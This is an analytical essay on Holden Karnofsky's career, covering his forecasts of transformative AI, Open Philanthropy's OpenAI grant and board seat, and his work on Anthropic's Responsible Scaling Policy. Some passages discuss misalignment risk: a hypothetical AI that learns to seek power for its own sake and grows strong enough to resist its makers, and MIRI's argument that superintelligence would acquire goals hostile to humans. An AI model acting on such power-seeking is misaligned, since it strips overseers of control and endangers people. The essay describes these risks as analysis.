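# Holden Karnofsky's path from Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's board to Anthropic

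## Karnofsky's career and his argument about AI

Holden Karnofsky is an American nonprofit executive turned AI safety strategist. He co-founded two of the best-known organisations in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find where money and work do the most good. He now works at Anthropic, which trains some of the world's most capable AI models. People who worry about AI still argue over his years on OpenAI's board, his decision to join a company that builds the technology he warns about, and how fully he and his employers disclosed his conflicts of interest.

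After Harvard, Karnofsky worked at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, where he met Elie Hassenfeld. In 2007 the two quit to run GiveWell, which recommends charities based on the evidence for them. GiveWell later partnered with Good Ventures, the private foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that Karnofsky co-founded with the couple, grew out of that partnership. Sources date its founding to 2011, when its forerunner GiveWell Labs began; to 2014, when the project took the name Open Philanthropy; or to 2017, when it began operating independently of GiveWell. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

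Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy as chief executive and later as co-chief executive. From 2017 to 2021 he also held a seat on OpenAI's board that came with an Open Philanthropy grant. In 2023 he took leave to work on AI safety, then stepped down as co-chief executive and became director of AI strategy. The next year he was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, where he wrote about voluntary safety commitments by AI companies. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. According to Harvard's biography page, *Holden Karnofsky*, his work at Anthropic focuses on designing the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks as its models grow more capable.

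### The "Most Important Century" essays

Karnofsky had published most of his reasoning for this turn towards AI by the end of 2021. That summer, he argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that the 21st century could be the most important in human history, because AI might speed up science so much that a deeply unfamiliar future arrives within decades. In his summary of the series, *The "most important century" blog post series*, he claimed little originality and credited years of discussion with effective altruists and the overlapping rationalist community. He named Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei as sources of much of his thinking. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had influenced Karnofsky's thinking before Karnofsky worked there.

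The series opens with an objection that had kept Karnofsky sceptical for years, that people who believe they live at the turning point of history are usually fooling themselves. *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* replies that the alternatives are just as odd. Karnofsky thought that technology developed this century could make it possible for humans, or their digital descendants, to settle the galaxy. A more cautious reader might expect this to take 500 years, or 100,000, but on a timeline of the galaxy these dates are all less than a pixel apart. That reader therefore also has to believe that we live just before an almost lifeless galaxy fills up.

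One way to reject Karnofsky's conclusion is to deny that anyone will ever settle the galaxy. He listed reasons why nobody might: space settlement could prove impossible or unwanted, or humanity could destroy itself first. He thought it more likely than not that one of these would prevent settlement, but not close to certain, since near-certainty would take great confidence about the limits of technology or the choices of distant generations. Karnofsky also cited the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of other civilisations. He favoured the explanation that intelligent life hardly ever arises, which would mean that our species has already passed the most improbable steps. He wrote that signs of intelligent life elsewhere would move him a long way from his view.

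Karnofsky's argument weakens the presumption against living at a special time, but a reader can accept all of it and still expect galactic settlement to take 100,000 years. Karnofsky granted that this slower view lacks the same urgency for people alive now. Showing that this century is special requires a separate argument.

### Why present growth cannot last

Part of it comes from economics. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for as long as anyone alive can remember, and most people picture the future as more of the same. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, worked out what more of the same would require. At 2% a year the economy doubles about every 35 years. Over 8,200 years it grows by a factor of

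1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70.

For comparison, he estimated the number of atoms in the Milky Way. A high estimate of the galaxy's mass is 4.5 × 10^12 suns, at about 2 × 10^30 kilograms each. Dividing by the mass of a hydrogen atom, 1.67 × 10^-27 kilograms, gives about 5.4 × 10^69 atoms. The true number should be lower, since hydrogen is the lightest element, but Karnofsky rounded up to 10^70. Nobody could leave the galaxy in the time available without travelling far faster than light. Each atom would then have to support about three economies the size of today's, or about six on the unrounded figure. Even at 1% annual growth, the economy would reach the same size after only some 16,000 years.

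Some readers objected that growth measures value, and that creative people might keep raising the quality of life without using more matter. Karnofsky addressed this objection at length in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He had already allowed in the original essay that such an economy is imaginable, but only after a transformation of human life far beyond anything in history, and he would not bet on it. That seems a fair answer, because he was arguing against the expectation of business as usual, and a world that packs several of today's economies into every atom would not fit that expectation.

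So growth at today's rate must slow or end. The calculation doesn't show when, or that growth will speed up first. A hundred years at 2% multiplies the economy by about seven, which the number of atoms doesn't rule out. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky acknowledged the retort that he should call back in a few thousand years. The limit does support the more modest claim that if growth this fast can last at most another 82 centuries or so, ours is probably among the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be.

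Karnofsky saw three ways for the present period to end: growth could fade, a catastrophe could bring civilisation down, or growth could accelerate until it hit physical limits. He supported the third possibility with the longer historical record, which shows growth speeding up over the past several thousand years. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a curve to that history, and the curve reaches infinity this century. Karnofsky took infinity as shorthand for the fastest growth that physical limits allow. He also noted an open debate over whether Roodman had chosen the right shape of curve. The objection is serious because the forecast of an explosion depends on that choice.

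### How AI could restart the acceleration

The essays also offer an explanation for accelerating growth. For most of history, more resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas produced more resources. In a toy example from Karnofsky's summary of the series, eight people live on eight units of food and have one idea each, and every idea multiplies the harvest by 1.5. The harvest becomes 8 × 1.5^8, or about 205 units, which feeds 205 people, who have 205 ideas. This loop broke a couple of centuries ago, when families stopped using extra wealth to have more children. Growth then made people richer without greatly increasing the population, and the supply of new ideas stopped accelerating.

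Anything that could turn resources back into minds would restart the feedback loop. Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* introduced this point with an imaginary machine that instantly copies people. His realistic candidate is a kind of AI he called PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defines it as AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be a single system or a collection of systems, and it need not match people at everything. Karnofsky hoped this narrower target would let him avoid old arguments about "artificial general intelligence".

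Karnofsky thought PASTA might emerge from many separately trained models, and did not expect anyone to build it in one deliberate project. Companies would train models to write papers, design experiments or criticise blueprints, using the records of people who already do such work. Other models would learn to judge whether a paper is original or contains errors, and their assessments would help train better paper-writing models. "Manager" models would divide up the work. Over time, these systems together might be able to do all the research tasks that had required a person. More computing power would then provide more AI researchers, which would find cheaper ways to create still more. He wrote that in 2021 AI played only a supporting role in innovation, and the slow growth of the human population still held the process back.

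To illustrate how far this might go, Karnofsky asked readers of *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* to imagine a computer simulation of a person that reacts to a virtual world as the person would. Anyone could copy such a mind as easily as a file and run it perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than a brain. A digital researcher could make hundreds of temporary copies to try different approaches to a problem, then keep and copy the one that succeeded. PASTA might invent the technology, or fill the same economic role itself, since AI systems can also be copied and sped up.

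Karnofsky also explained in the essay why he thought the early years would matter so much. Whoever controls a virtual environment could program it to reset whenever a ruler or a creed began to lose its hold, so a tyranny or a good constitution might last for an enormously long time. He thought the result could be very good or very bad, and that how people first set up the environment could determine which.

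Karnofsky warned that PASTA itself could be dangerous because it might develop goals its makers did not intend. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting a vast set of numbers until the network gets good results, but they can learn very little about its "thinking" from those numbers. He imagined a system that earns approval during training whenever it gains control of more electric power, because more power often goes with advancing technology. The system might come to pursue power supply for its own sake, and its makers might not notice until it was strong enough to resist them. He presented this as one possibility among several.

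The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has warned about such systems for two decades, draws a much darker conclusion from similar premises. Karnofsky hedged with "might" and "perhaps", but the institute's *The Problem*, from August 2025, argues that catastrophe is the expected result of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with present methods. According to the paper, developers train an AI to behave in certain ways but cannot choose or inspect the goals that the AI develops as a result, so a superintelligence would very likely end up with goals that leave no room for humans.

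Because neural networks are opaque, both sides have good reason to think that developers could miss a dangerous goal. Opacity alone does not show how often training produces one. The frequency matters because careful people inside an AI company may be able to improve the outcome if it depends on details, but they are helping to bring catastrophe closer if it is the default however careful the builders are.

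### His odds in 2021

In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky estimated "more than a 10% chance" of transformative AI by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. By transformative AI he meant AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", with the Industrial Revolution as the most recent comparable event. This definition is loose enough that two people could agree on every fact about 2036 and still disagree over whether transformative AI had arrived.

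The numbers drew on a survey of AI researchers and a set of reports, most of them from Open Philanthropy. *Bio Anchors*, by Ajeya Cotra, estimated what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks humans do, and when somebody could afford to. *Brain Computation* estimated how much computing a brain does. *Semi-informative Priors* based its forecast only on how long people had been trying, how much they had invested and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. The remaining reports tested whether transformative AI this century was too outlandish an idea to consider. *Explosive Growth* found no good economic reason to rule it out, Roodman's curve implied explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, and *Past AI Forecasts* concluded that people often exaggerate how wrong early AI predictions were.

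| Estimate, as Karnofsky gave it in 2021 | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| *Bio Anchors* | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| *Semi-informative Priors* | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own | more than 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |

Karnofsky's own odds are close to those from the survey and *Bio Anchors*, and far above those from *Semi-informative Priors*. Neither the survey nor *Bio Anchors* gives his estimate very firm support. Slightly different wording in the survey produced much later dates, and Karnofsky suspected that the researchers who answered it had not thought hard about the question. *Bio Anchors* depends on the assumption that a brain's computing power is a useful guide to what transformative AI requires.

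He acknowledged other weaknesses, including that he was co-chief executive of the organisation behind many of the reports. He also agreed with critics that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. Outside experts had reviewed several of the reports, but no field of AI forecasting existed to reach a consensus. He thought waiting for a consensus was as unwise as waiting for certainty at the start of a pandemic. Karnofsky, who now works for the AI developer Anthropic, added that people should not rely exclusively on AI researchers for such forecasts, any more than on solar or oil companies for forecasts of climate change. AI researchers "certainly have part of the picture", he wrote, but forecasting AI is a different activity from building it.

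### The evidence by late 2026

In 2021 Karnofsky could only suppose that AI would speed up the development of better AI. The best public evidence that it now does is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

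METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later jump, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

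Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, and METR says much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Public models offer a partial check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later METR study, evaluated public models and also found rapid improvement, along with growing difficulty in measuring it.

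Readers have drawn very different lessons from the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took it as a sign that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their own successors, could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. METR's staff, in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

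The direction of the evidence matters more to Karnofsky's argument than the exact multiple. AI now does enough of the work at one leading company to change the pace of its research, with ten years left before 2036. His "more than 10%" was a minimum, and it looks low. The odds he gave in 2025 were for a good outcome, which is a separate question. However, METR measured progress on well-specified tasks in one industry, while PASTA would have to cover all the human work that science needs, much of which no benchmark specifies well.

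Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, dispute the inference from faster research to a transformed world. They call AI a transformative general-purpose technology and want evidence on the prospects of recursive self-improvement. But they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast society is transformed more than the progress of the models does. They argue against the belief, which they attribute to many chief executives of AI companies, that superintelligence will remove these bottlenecks. *AI as Normal Technology*, which two of them wrote and the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, made a related case. It compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything and still count as normal technologies.

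Karnofsky's essays offer a partial answer. He conceded that digital minds would lack bodies, but argued that they would not need to do every job. They would only need to be able to produce more computers, because more computers mean more minds. His argument therefore depends on chip factories, power stations and the people who approve and build them. If he is right, AI should soon speed up the approval and construction of these facilities too. Kapoor and colleagues' view implies instead that the models will keep improving while construction, regulation and working habits change at about their old speed. METR's estimate concerns only the models, so it is compatible with either view.

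## The OpenAI grant and board seat, 2017 to 2021

Karnofsky was acting on the possibility of transformative AI four years before he published those odds. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab just over a year old, and Karnofsky joined the lab's board.

Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote on its grant page that it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years as general support. Karnofsky and one other director would jointly oversee the lab's safety and governance work, and Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week for staff meetings. He expected to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), close analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

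### What Open Philanthropy wanted

OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this broader partnership in response. It thought a plain donation would probably do some good, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership, and above all on the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. By that reasoning, the case for the grant is weaker if Karnofsky had little influence at OpenAI.

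Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely be extraordinarily important, with far more influence over events than organisations that work only on reducing the risks. It knew of only two groups, OpenAI and DeepMind, that clearly had leading research, top talent and an explicit aim of building transformative AI. It thought close involvement with one of them could make safety research more respectable and improve career options for people who wanted to do it. It also doubted that anyone could plan well ten or more years ahead, and preferred a working relationship that would let it respond to events.

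When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI broadly, which Open Philanthropy thought could backfire if some breakthroughs had to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI, though it expected that new ones might arise.

The size of the grant reflected what Open Philanthropy called hits-based giving. Karnofsky, who gave final approval to grants with Cari Tuna, compared the approach to venture capital in a talk recorded in *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event June 6, 2017* (2017). A funder might make ten bets and accept that nine would achieve nothing, as long as the tenth did enough good to make up for them. It isn't fair to judge such a funder on one failure, but the funder does need to find out which bets succeeded.

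For the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy listed three questions to ask later:

- Had the partnership made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities, or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups?
- How closely did Open Philanthropy agree with OpenAI's leaders about the main risks?

Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally each year and more deeply at the end of the three years, when it would consider a renewal.

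### Hoffman's objection

Within weeks, the blogger Ben Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the low price should worry people. The grant was 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. He reasoned that if OpenAI was giving up a board seat for so little money, it must be getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's approval of OpenAI as an AI safety project. By his count, the grant was also larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

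Open Philanthropy's own figures for that year fit his count. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky put the year's grants on AI risk at about $40 million, including $30 million to OpenAI. Three grants for technical safety research, including one to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, totaled another $6.5 million.

Hoffman's claim about approval is harder to test. One commenter on his post pointed out that OpenAI already had famous founders, ample funding and all the talent it wanted, and asked for evidence that it needed anyone's approval. Hoffman replied that he meant people who would come to the subject later. They would see that Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI as part of its safety work, that it also funded the other safety groups, and that none of them had spoken out about OpenAI's problems. They would conclude that everyone approved. This could well have happened,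 but neither side offered evidence that the grant had changed anyone's decision about where to work or give. Open Philanthropy had hoped the deal would give safety research more legitimacy, while Hoffman worried that OpenAI would gain the legitimacy instead.

Another commenter noted that backers had pledged the $1 billion but not necessarily paid it, so $30 million might matter a lot to OpenAI. Hoffman answered that this would make the grant worse, because Open Philanthropy would then be enlarging an organisation he thought increased the risk from AI.

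Later evidence supports the commenter. According to KTVU's *Live updates* on the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk was the nonprofit's main early funder and gave $38 million in its first years, so $30 million was a lot of money for OpenAI. This makes Hoffman's inference from the low price much weaker, but it makes his other objection, that the grant may have helped OpenAI move faster, more serious.

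### OpenAI during Karnofsky's term

OpenAI's plans soon required more money than Open Philanthropy could provide. According to its published timeline, OpenAI realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power. That year Musk and his co-founders considered creating a for-profit subsidiary. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that one plan would have given Musk a majority interest and the power to fill four of 12 board seats.

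Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI's announcement listed the remaining directors as Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Sam Altman and Karnofsky. For a short time, Karnofsky was the only one of the four directors who had not co-founded the lab. OpenAI soon appointed more outsiders. By the end of 2020 he was one of eight directors, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, a history reconstructed from tax filings and archived web pages.

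In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm controlled by the nonprofit's board, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The nonprofit's 2020 tax filing, published by ProPublica, shows only about $2.7 million in contributions. Any leverage Open Philanthropy had as a donor must have shrunk once OpenAI could raise such large sums from investors. But through his board vote, Karnofsky now helped govern a much more powerful company.

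At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and went on to found Anthropic. Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes a New York Times report that a senior scientist who left to form Anthropic had first gone to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out. The newspaper cited three people familiar with the attempt. Karnofsky was a director during these years and had been engaged to Daniela Amodei when the grant began. If the report is right, the board he sat on faced a dispute over who should lead OpenAI, and he was badly placed to judge it impartially. It is not publicly known whether he took part or stood aside.

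Very little public evidence shows what Karnofsky argued for or how he voted on these matters. Musk's lawsuit might have produced some. KTVU reports that the three-week trial brought out private messages, emails and Brockman's journal before the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims. Karnofsky did come up in October 2025, when a lawyer for OpenAI questioned Sutskever under oath about another director, Helen Toner. The lawyer also asked about Karnofsky's connection to Open Philanthropy and his marriage to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever confirmed the marriage and said nothing about Karnofsky's work on the board.

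### Defences of the seat

Karnofsky defended the grant in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, an interview released in January 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the risk of doing harm through philanthropy. He conceded that faster AI progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents, and that it probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He treated the grant as a separate matter because much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He called that important but gave no example of a decision he had changed. The published transcript garbles his overall verdict, so it is unclear whether he counted the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones.

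A more detailed but unofficial defence comes from an anonymous commenter who reported having talked to Karnofsky and reread correspondence from the time. The commenter wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. The commenter also saw essentially no chance that OpenAI would have failed to get started without the grant. Either the other early backers would have given more, or OpenAI would have run short of cash sooner and created its for-profit arm earlier than 2019. In the second case, the grant might have slowed OpenAI's turn towards investors.

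Critics reply that AI research depends partly on luck, and more money buys more attempts. Suppose that each big experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract large investors. A lab with only $30 million would have a

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%

chance of at least one such result. A lab that already had $100 million would have a 63% chance without the extra $30 million and a 73% chance with it. The numbers are invented, and real experiments build on one another. Still, they show why the dispute over speed depends on how easily OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere. With so many wealthy backers it probably could have found much of it, although Musk's $38 million suggests that pledges didn't turn into cash very quickly.

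The commenter's defence also weakens part of Karnofsky's own. If OpenAI would have done just as well without the grant, then Open Philanthropy can't take credit for the existence of a relatively careful lab. The case for the grant then depends almost entirely on what Karnofsky achieved from inside, and his defenders describe his role but don't cite any particular result. The commenter pointed out that legal duties may limit what anyone can disclose, and that one director's influence is hard to prove on any board. Both points are reasonable explanations for the lack of evidence, but neither shows that he achieved anything.

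Open Philanthropy was in the best position to evaluate the grant. In his report on 2017, Karnofsky wrote that staff had completed an internal review of the AI grants and might publish a summary. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the deeper review planned for the end of the three years, if staff carried it out. Of that review's three questions, outsiders can confidently answer only the second. OpenAI remained one of the leading groups, as Open Philanthropy had predicted when few funders were paying attention. That was a good forecast, but OpenAI's leading position also makes the consequences worse if the grant did speed it up.

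### His departure and Toner's appointment

Loeber found no press release about Karnofsky's resignation but dates it to the autumn of 2021, noting that OpenAI removed his name from its online list of directors between October and November. Loeber also writes that Karnofsky cited a potential conflict of interest because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. This explanation fits the dates and is probably right, but Loeber doesn't point to a statement by Karnofsky, OpenAI or Open Philanthropy confirming it.

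On 8 September 2021 OpenAI (2021) announced that Helen Toner was joining its board. Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the announcement mentioned her earlier work at Open Philanthropy but not Karnofsky. *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, a Wall Street Journal interview reprinted by Kanebridge News, describes Karnofsky as Toner's former manager and says that she succeeded him on the board.

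Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked Toner as his successor, partly because Loeber thought the seat was permanent. A reader of the timeline objected that Open Philanthropy's deal had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky could have recommended a successor but not imposed one. The grant page lists a three-year term for the money but no end date for the seat. Karnofsky told Patel that Open Philanthropy had obtained the seat "for a few years", which favours the reader's view. He may well have recommended Toner, but the other directors were probably free to reject her.

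On 17 November 2023 Toner, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive. The board had six members, including Altman and Brockman, so the other three could not have formed a majority without Toner's vote. Employees revolted, Altman returned within days, and Toner resigned. Toner (2023) wrote in her resignation statement that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company and that its members had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. She later testified in Musk's case that the company's leaders routinely left directors uninformed and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. Directors who joined after the dismissal have rejected her account of events.

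Nobody has shown that Open Philanthropy or Karnofsky had any part in Toner's vote to remove Altman, which she cast two years after Karnofsky left the board and more than three years after the grant's term ended. She also says that safety was not the reason for it. Someone who thinks Altman should have gone could still say that the seat Open Philanthropy got with its $30 million grant nearly brought that about. Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, complained that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have set back the benefits of AI, as quoted by Kanebridge News. Both readings assume that Toner was in some sense voting on Open Philanthropy's behalf.

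The episode suggests limits to what a seat like Karnofsky's could achieve. Open Philanthropy had hoped to influence OpenAI through regular contact and discussion, and his plan to visit every week would have kept him better informed than Toner says she was. But in an open conflict, even a majority of the board could not enforce its decision against the staff. Fortune (2024) reported that six months later, after key safety researchers had left, OpenAI disbanded their team. If Karnofsky did strengthen safety work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2021, some of that gain may not have lasted.

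In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that now oversees the company, appointed Paul Christiano to a similar role on its board. Christiano was working at OpenAI in 2017 and was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers when it made the grant. He also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI.

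## The move to Anthropic and the argument over working there

When Christiano joined that board, Karnofsky had been an Anthropic employee for about twenty months. In February 2025, Anthropic confirmed that his title was "member of technical staff" and that he reported to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer (Mathews and Goldman, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, 2025). A spokesperson said he worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and on safety planning for highly advanced AI.

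Anthropic does not appear to have announced a different title for him since then, but his title understates his influence on the RSP. Anthropic adopted the policy in September 2023, and Karnofsky has written that he began spending a lot of time advising on it about a year later, before he joined the staff. He led the development of its third version, released in February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

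### If-then commitments

The RSP grew out of an idea that Karnofsky had helped develop. In 2023 he worked with METR on a proposal that AI companies state in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and how they would respond. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, he called such promises if-then commitments. The developer promises to have particular safeguards in place if a model has a particular dangerous ability, and to delay the model's development or release if those safeguards aren't ready.

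Karnofsky expected these promises to do most of their good by leading to regulation. He also saw that careful companies might keep them while careless ones rushed ahead, so he suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a competitor without such limits was close to building more capable models.

Anthropic's policy, for example, covers a model's ability to help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons. One way to test for this ability is a randomised trial comparing people who have the model's help with people who don't. If Anthropic cannot make a good case that the risk is low, it must apply safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These include limits on access, tighter security against theft, and classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations and block dangerous answers even when a user has found a way to trick the model.

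Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. Nine months later Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. He concluded he had been wrong to imagine a single line between safe and dangerous models. A company might spend a long time in a "grey zone", unable to show that its models are safe or convince others that they are dangerous. This is a serious problem for if-then commitments, because governments are unlikely to act on a warning that the evidence doesn't clearly support.

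### How the policy changed

The first RSP required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not have the safeguards ready in time. After Karnofsky joined, the company revised the policy in March and May 2025, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Williams and Freund's comparison of the old and new policies shows that the February 2026 revision went much further.

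| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | A commitment to pause if the required safeguards were not ready | No such commitment |
| Security against theft by states | A requirement at higher levels of ability | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one being a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | One threshold, a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
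| Public assessment of risk | Reports on individual models | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers internal models that pose significant extra risk |
| Future safety work | Broad standards with little detail | A public roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost. Outside review of a Risk Report became compulsory only if the model could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in sensitive fields and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has the same main parts.

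Karnofsky published an explanation of version 3.0 on the day Anthropic released it. He wrote that he had pushed for the change since February 2025, a month after he joined, and that he took significant responsibility for it. The next safeguards under the old policy would have included protecting models from theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready without a pause that might last years. He thought a pause by one company would probably help its competitors and look like a false alarm.

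He also thought the old policy made honest risk assessment harder. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, which would badly hurt the company. Karnofsky wrote that this created enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he had felt the pressure himself.

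Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treated the revision as a matter of trust, since Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments. He noted that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them. Other critics said that people had chosen careers partly because they relied on the promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that this was probably partly true, though he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

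The escape clause supports Karnofsky's claim that he never meant companies to pause alone while others raced ahead. But readers of the old RSP could easily have missed the clause, because Anthropic had put it in a footnote. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the revision but came to accept it. They preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic was unlikely to keep, but thought the change made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

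### Karnofsky's case for working inside

Karnofsky gave his reasons for joining in a July 2025 interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He began by warning that he was not neutral. Because he is married to Anthropic's president, nobody would see him as independent wherever he worked, and independence is much of what a nonprofit has to offer. He did not think everyone concerned about AI safety should join Anthropic.

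Karnofsky thought a company with leading models could reduce risk in ways that other organisations could not. It could develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, and test practices that regulators might later require. If a reputation for responsibility helped it to hire, competitors would have to improve their own reputations. It could also study how powerful models behave in tests and everyday use, and publish its findings. A few years earlier he had doubted that any company could do this and still compete. He now thought Anthropic was doing both, but warned that this might not last.

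Karnofsky compared this approach to Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Advocates it funded asked grocers and fast-food companies to pledge to sell only cage-free eggs, and a few protesters were often enough to win a pledge. He guessed that companies had kept about half of these pledges, perhaps more. He believed that only government policy could reduce the risk from AI to a low level, but he thought companies could take many cheap measures to reduce it in the meantime. The egg campaigns show that companies will accept cheap reforms. But the pressure came from outside the companies, so the comparison supports working for an advocacy group at least as much as it supports working for Anthropic.

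Karnofsky rated humanity's handling of AI as close to 0 out of 10, yet he put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 50/50 even if people remain reckless. He thought the first AI systems at about human level might be somewhat misaligned without all of them seeking power, and that fairly simple measures could get useful work out of them. A few months of such work might amount to millions of person-years of safety research before anyone built superintelligence. If the odds are about even, and not as bad as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believes, modest improvements at one company could change the outcome.

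Karnofsky disagreed with the many people who think it is simply wrong to help build something as dangerous as AI. They picture a race that everyone would like to slow down, in which each new participant makes things worse. He said this described AI badly, because many developers do not believe in the risks or are willing to take them. He expected Anthropic's competitors to be delighted if it slowed down. He thought progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry. He would welcome that slowdown by itself, but expected the overall effect of their leaving to be bad.

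The argument depends heavily on the slowdown being slight, and Karnofsky gave no calculation. He also said that many people think Anthropic has the best models in the world. Removing such a company would make little difference only if its competitors were close behind and could quickly hire its staff and attract its investors.

Some jobs inside a company affect its models more directly, because they involve decisions about how the models should behave that outsiders can criticise but not make. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining to help design the character and constitution of Anthropic's model, Claude.

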